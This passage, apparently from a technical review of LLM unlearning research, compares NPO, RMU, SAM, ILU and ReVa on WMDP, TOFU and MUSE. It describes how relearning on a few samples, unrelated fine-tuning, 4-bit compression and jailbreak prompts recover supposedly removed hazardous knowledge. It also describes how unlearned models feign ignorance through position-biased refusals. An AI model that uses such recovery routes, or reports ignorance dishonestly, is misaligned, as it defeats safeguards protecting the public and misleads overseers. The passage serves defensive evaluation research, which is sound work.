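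WMDP has no retrained model, and multiple choice makes guessing especially easy. A model that picked one of four letters at random would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. RMU's rising leak@k for accuracy on WMDP could therefore come partly from varied guesses. NPO stayed at 26% however many samples Reisizadeh and colleagues took, and its free answers were mostly gibberish. When they removed the options and had a language model grade the free answers, RMU still leaked more as k grew, as long as sampling was highly random. This is better evidence that knowledge survived, because there were no options to guess from.

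How much a leak matters depends on what someone wants to protect. A single sampled answer that contains a private address may do harm. But someone who samples 128 answers to learn a dangerous fact has to work out which one is right, unless the right answer keeps coming up. Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p, a common setting, restricts the model to its most likely tokens. With a strict limit, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with k, but a company can impose such a limit only on its own service.

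Reisizadeh and colleagues' remedy, RULE, samples answers from the current model, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains again. Its TOFU score of 0.041 is less impressive than it looks, because RULE selected its training examples using the same questions and entailment score as the test. On MUSE, where the training and test questions did not overlap, RULE lowered BLUR-NPO's score at k = 128 only from 0.79 to 0.68. It also reduced the score on retained material from 0.24 to 0.20.

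A model can also reveal material it was meant to forget while giving a wrong answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, a 2025 paper by Changsheng Wang and others in Liu's group, addresses models that write out their reasoning before answering, and aims to make them forget those reasoning traces as well as the answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues followed its three-level grading for WMDP, which records whether a text supports the correct answer, contains relevant knowledge, or is uninformative. In one case, an RMU model chose a wrong option, but its written response contained part of the correct one. The middle grade needs careful handling because it may also include ordinary biology that the model was supposed to keep.

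### Is a refusal evidence of forgetting?

Reisizadeh and colleagues also added a fifth option to the WMDP questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the original model 12.4%. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, another paper co-authored by Liu, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices are accurate reports of ignorance by replacing "I don't know" with "I like the weather in California". One NPO model chose the fifth option 71.0% of the time with "I don't know" and 71.1% with the sentence about the weather.

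They then shuffled the order of the answers. NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Its earlier preference had therefore been for the last position. The original model chose them 9.9% and 3.7% of the time, a wider gap than for any unlearned model in the test, so unlearning had, if anything, made the choice less sensitive to meaning. On ordinary WMDP questions, a model that picks by position will score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, regardless of what it still knows. Repeating each question with its options in a different order would reveal this.

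Gu and colleagues define honest unlearning as requiring a model to keep its utility and honesty on the knowledge it retains. The model must also lose the information it was meant to forget and consistently acknowledge this, without inventing a substitute. They tested nine methods on WMDP biology, mainly with Zephyr, and none met the whole standard. Many of the failures were in utility.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Factual questions answered correctly | Instructions followed (%) |
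|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 57.5 | 1,597 | 98.4 |
| BLUR | 57.7 | 1,560 | 98.4 |
| ME+GD | 54.0 | 1,496 | 98.4 |
| IDK+AP | 57.5 | 1,502 | 26.6 |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4 |
| NPO, NPO+SAM, GradDiff, GA+SAM | 42.4 to 45.7 | 53 each | 0.0 |

Four methods got exactly 53 questions right, which is probably what a broken model scores by default. They still had MMLU scores in the forties, so multiple choice showed only part of the damage. IDK+AP kept its MMLU score almost intact while losing most of its ability to follow instructions.

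To test refusals, Gu and colleagues used about 1,200 free-answer questions. Whenever a model refused, they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, and told it to answer only yes or no. The RMU model refused 1.4% of the questions and kept to its refusal on 0.2%. BLUR, here a version of RMU, refused 8.8% and kept to its refusal on 6.6%. An RMU model trained further to answer "I don't know" refused 63.4% but kept to its refusal on only 26.2%.

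Their method, ReVa, starts from an RMU model and gives it 20 unanswerable questions. It averages the model's internal activity just before it replies, then trains the model to produce similar activity on forget-set text. The ReVa model refused 60.9% of the questions and kept refusing on 45.4%. Applying the method to BLUR gave corresponding rates of 64.3% and 63.0%. In a longer test with five rounds of rephrased questions, refusals fell from 64.0% to 25.5%.

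The second question is a weak test of honesty. A model that answers "no" has dropped its refusal without revealing anything, and one that tends to answer "yes" will look consistent. For another honesty measure, the model is asked whether its earlier answer was reasonable, and "yes" again counts as success. BLUR with ReVa had the highest scores on both, so some of its apparent honesty could be a tendency to agree. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only WMDP and did not study relearning, and that ReVa still does poorly on multiple-choice questions.

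The results also show that refusal and forgetting can occur separately. On a second model, IDK+AP raised refusals from 5.9% to 15.0% but left WMDP accuracy at 70.7%, compared with 71.1% before unlearning. RMU brings accuracy close to chance but hardly ever produces a refusal. ReVa's refusals don't prove forgetting either. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa without first applying RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and refusals at 2.4%, so the forgetting had come from RMU.

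Even a retrained model can fail the honesty standard. In the leak@k experiments, the retrained model confidently gave a wrong name when asked to name one of the forgotten TOFU authors. That answer is acceptable for a deletion request, but Gu and colleagues would count it as a fabrication. A user may well prefer a refusal, which is reasonable to ask of a product but goes beyond removing the influence of the data.

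Some researchers include refusal in the forgetting score. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to explain why they are declining a question. They have a language model grade the replies from 0 to 10 for relevance, rejection and helpfulness, and call the average "unlearning quality". On WMDP biology, their method scored 7.01, NPO scored about 0.06, and the original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.36. Their method still scored 5.50 without the part of the training that directly makes the original text less likely. A measure that ranks an untouched model above NPO mostly reflects how the model replies, so a developer would need a separate test to find out whether the hazardous knowledge is still there.

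## Experiments that try to bring the knowledge back: relearning, fine-tuning, compression and jailbreaks

Liu argued in his talk *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning has to be "deep", so that nobody can easily recover what it removed. Ordinary safety training shapes a model's responses, but in Liu's view unlearning should erase the knowledge behind them. He gave the talk in December 2025 in the International Neural Network Society's webinar series, according to the *Talks & Workshops* page of his website.

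Liu describes a model that has unlearned a list of people's ID numbers and answers "I don't know" when asked for Levi's. Someone then fine-tunes it on the ID numbers of two other people, and it gives Levi's number correctly. Liu compares this to a boy who is told to take the rubbish out but hides it in his room. His mother sees no rubbish and praises him. When the room starts to smell, she gives the dog a small sample of rubbish to sniff, and the dog finds the rest. The ID numbers are only an illustration, but they would make a very good test because the other two people's numbers contain no information about Levi's.

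### Unlearning as a game over the weights

In the two-player game that the 2024 review suggested, the attacker searched for prompts. In Liu's talk, the attacker instead adds a small change δ to the unlearned model's weights θ. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, a paper from Liu's group for the ICML conference, write the game as

minimize over θ: [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ)] + λ ℓ_r(θ)

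The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten, ℓ_r is the retain loss, and ρ limits how far the opponent can move the weights. When ρ is small, the opponent's best move is to go straight up the steepest slope of the forget loss. The first term is then approximately

ℓ_f(θ) + ρ ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

The added part measures how steep the loss is. Training therefore favors weights at which the model has forgotten and small changes in any direction have little effect. This is called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and other researchers first developed it to help models perform well on new data.

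The group used NPO to unlearn WMDP biology from Zephyr, then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a few samples from the forget set. The table gives WMDP accuracy in percent. The original model scored about 64%.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 samples, one pass | 60 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO+SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO + random weight changes | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
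| NPO + weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

SAM slowed the recovery but did not prevent it. It protects only against changes smaller than ρ, and a real attacker can make larger ones. Making ρ ten times larger interfered with the unlearning. The last two columns involve the same amount of training, yet with SAM, sixty different samples restored much more than three passes over twenty. SAM also helped RMU, but RMU+SAM remained weaker than NPO+SAM. Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while relearning can change them all.

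### Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks

Many people fine-tune a model for their own purposes without wanting to recover anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, another ICML paper from the group, tried to make unlearning survive this. They added a penalty to the unlearning loss, calculated on an unrelated dataset D:

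λ ‖∇_w ℓ(w · model output; D)‖², evaluated at w = 1

The penalty is small when scaling the model's output slightly up or down would hardly change its loss on D. The idea is that the model then needs little adjustment for the unrelated task, so later fine-tuning should change it less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the method invariant LLM unlearning (ILU). GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, worked as D on its own, and adding two more datasets brought no further gain.

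They fine-tuned each Zephyr model on six unrelated tasks, including news classification and paraphrase detection. The third column below shows WMDP biology accuracy averaged over the six tasks and over three points during training. The last column shows accuracy after one training pass over 60 samples from the forget set.

| Model | After unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning | After relearning |
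|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 63 | – |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 63 |
| NPO+ILU | 44 | 44 | 50 |
| NPO+SAM | 44 | – | 46 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| RMU+ILU | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| RMU+SAM | 34 | – | 40 |

Fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to biology undid most of RMU's forgetting, and ILU prevented nearly all of that loss. SAM resisted relearning on the forget set better than ILU did.

The two papers also show why the size of a rise in accuracy can mislead. With NPO+SAM, accuracy rose by 29 points in the first paper, from 26% to 55%, but by only two in the second, from 44% to 46%, although both used one pass over 60 samples. The second model had forgotten much less before the attack, so it had less to regain. Robustness results should therefore include the accuracy before and after the attack as well as the difference.

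On MUSE's news articles, NPO had reduced verbatim memorization from 58.40 to 2.53, but fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, brought it back to 57.27. Those puzzles can't have taught the model to reproduce BBC articles, so the text must still have been in the weights. With ILU the score stayed at 0, which is strong resistance to fine-tuning. But even unrelated fluent English would share some words with the original, so a score of 0 is also a reason to check whether the model still writes fluently.

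Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. With NPO, fine-tuning moved them partly back along the path unlearning had taken (the cosine between the two directions was −0.41). With ILU, it moved them almost at right angles to that path (the cosine was 0.09).

Adding ILU to NPO increased the computing time on Llama-3-8B from 15 minutes to 118. TAR, which simulates future fine-tuning during training, was about as robust as ILU but took more than five days.

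### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning compared

In their benchmark study of twelve methods, Fan and colleagues tested the same models with both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning. Relearning ran for 100 steps on the forget set, with four examples per step. Unrelated fine-tuning ran for 250 steps, with 32 examples per step, on GSM8K, film reviews (SST-2) or judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Relearning generally did more damage to the unlearning, though it used 400 examples and unrelated fine-tuning used 8,000.

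On Qwen2.5-14B, which unlearning method held up better depended on the test. Relearning raised WMDP accuracy from 36% to 69% for NPO and from 32% to 79% for RMU, so NPO held up better. After unrelated fine-tuning, WMDP accuracy was between 53% and 70% for NPO and between 32% and 36% for RMU. On this evidence, a developer worried about customers' routine fine-tuning would choose RMU, while one worried about deliberate recovery might choose NPO. NPO reached 70% after fine-tuning on MNLI, slightly above its 69% after relearning, so unrelated fine-tuning isn't always the milder test.

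The study associates this pattern with whole families of methods, but the group's results don't fully support that. In the Zephyr experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, unrelated fine-tuning left RMU at 58% and NPO at 53%, the opposite order. Those runs used a different model and continued until performance on the new task stopped improving. The two tests seem to measure different things, but these results don't establish that one method is always better on either test.

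Methods designed for robustness, including SAM, ILU and TAR, generally did better on both tests. The exception was RMU+LAT, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training and showed no consistent gain over plain RMU. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU+LAT protects the model only against changes very close to those made during training. They cite plots in which its forget loss is more irregular than TAR's. This evidence is suggestive but covers only two models.

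They also tested the models with automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Resistance to these prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning, perhaps because jailbreaks and relearning both use material from the forgotten domain. The SAM experiments fit this pattern, since jailbreaks recovered much of what NPO had removed but nothing from NPO+SAM. A relearning test might therefore roughly indicate how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks. But the correlation is based on only twelve methods, several of them variants of one another, so a relearning test can't replace testing with jailbreak prompts.

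### Compression, and why utility matters

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which can undo unlearning even without new training data. Fan and colleagues found that NPO's knowledge score on the Harry Potter books rose from 2.10 to 30.30 at 4 bits but hardly changed at 8 bits. A likely reason is that a 4-bit weight can take only sixteen values, so a weight that unlearning moved only slightly may round to the same value as it would have without unlearning.

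The same compression made the RMU model worse at answering questions in general. Its score on the retained material fell from 59.55 to 25.84, so the drop in its forget score from 24.44 to 8.16 is not evidence of better unlearning. On WMDP, 4-bit compression left NPO's accuracy at 28% and moved RMU's from 27% to 26%, while the MMLU score did not change for NPO and fell by four points for RMU. The risk that compression restores what was removed seems greater for text than for hazardous knowledge, though this comparison covers only two methods and one dataset of each kind.

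Low utility can also make a model look robust to attacks. Fan and colleagues suggest that NPO and similar methods may resist jailbreaks partly because they have damaged the model's ability to write. Their overall robustness ranking uses the change in accuracy after each attack, so a method that had forgotten nothing could score perfectly. IDK+AP ranked above DPO for robustness but last of the twelve methods for forgetting and utility combined.

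### Does relearning reveal knowledge or teach it?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that some tests add information to a model and then count it as recovered. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. After the researchers fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about these authors, its accuracy rose on other questions it had not trained on. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the data. With ten questions per author, some of the gain might also have come from related facts, unless the split kept each author's questions together.

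They raise the same objection to jailbreaks. In one experiment, they tuned a prompt on a copy of a model that had memorized the WMDP biology answers. The prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can carry information, though the prompt may also have helped the model use what it already knew. In another test, a prompt brought accuracy to 53.9% when the model chose a lettered option but only 26.3% when it wrote its own answers. This weakens the jailbreak comparison in the benchmark study, which used multiple choice.

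The objection applies most strongly to relearning on the forget set itself. The benchmark study used 400 examples of biosecurity text, almost as many as the 500 used for unlearning. Even a model with no knowledge of the subject would probably learn something from them, so some of RMU's rise from 32% to 79% on Qwen may be new learning. The comparison also omits the original Qwen model's score, which would at least show whether the RMU model scored higher after relearning than it had before unlearning. The problem is worse on MUSE, because the relearning samples come from the same books and articles that the test covers.

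Results from smaller relearning sets are harder to dismiss as new learning. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues (2024), in which five examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. The 20-sample tests in the SAM paper fall between this experiment and those with larger relearning sets. Comparing NPO with NPO+SAM in these tests is also fairer than looking at either score alone, because both models trained on the same amount of similar data.

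The objection mostly doesn't apply to the tests that fine-tune on unrelated tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on the same six tasks, and its biology accuracy stayed at about 63%. The tasks therefore taught it no biology that the test could detect, so the RMU model's rise to 58% must have come mostly from knowledge it still had. The objection doesn't apply to compression at all, because compression involves no training.

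The best control for relearning on the forget set would be to give the same training to a model that never knew the material. If that model rose to 45% and the unlearned model to 79%, only the 34-point difference would be evidence of hidden knowledge. TOFU and MUSE have retrained models that could serve as this control, but WMDP does not. Feng and colleagues propose that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information a test may add, but they admit that their ways of measuring this are rough.

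Another answer is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the others. Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, using facts that can't be guessed from one another. Fine-tuning on some of the facts recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had on the rest before unlearning. Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the information in an extra round of fine-tuning, as in TOFU and MUSE, than when it learned it in its original training.

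Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the split to Liu's methods as well as their own. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the right option.

| Model | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
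|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | – | 57.6 | – |
| NPO | 25.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO+SAM | 29.2 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 57.7 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU+SAM | 27.2 | 49.0 | 28.3 | 53.5 |

SAM made little difference to NPO or RMU, though it sometimes helped a lot in combination with other techniques. SAM alone helped much less than in the group's own tests, but the attack was also much longer, with 100 passes over the relearning facts. RMU resisted the attack better than NPO on both topics, the opposite of the result after relearning on Qwen.

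NPO's 66.7% on biology is higher than the original model's score, which again raises Feng and colleagues' objection that relearning may have taught the model something about the questions' format or about related facts. Xiao and colleagues' method provides a partial control. It concentrates the forgetting in features of the model's representations that vary little across the forget set, and they found that relearning restores these features less easily. After the same relearning, their best model scored only 26.4% on biology, with MMLU almost unchanged. If the relearning facts had contained the answers to the test questions, this model should have improved too, unless the method also makes biology harder to learn. The biology test has only about 29 questions, so SAM's 0.8-point advantage with RMU means little, but the gap between 26.4% and 66.7% is too large to be explained by the small number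 of questions.
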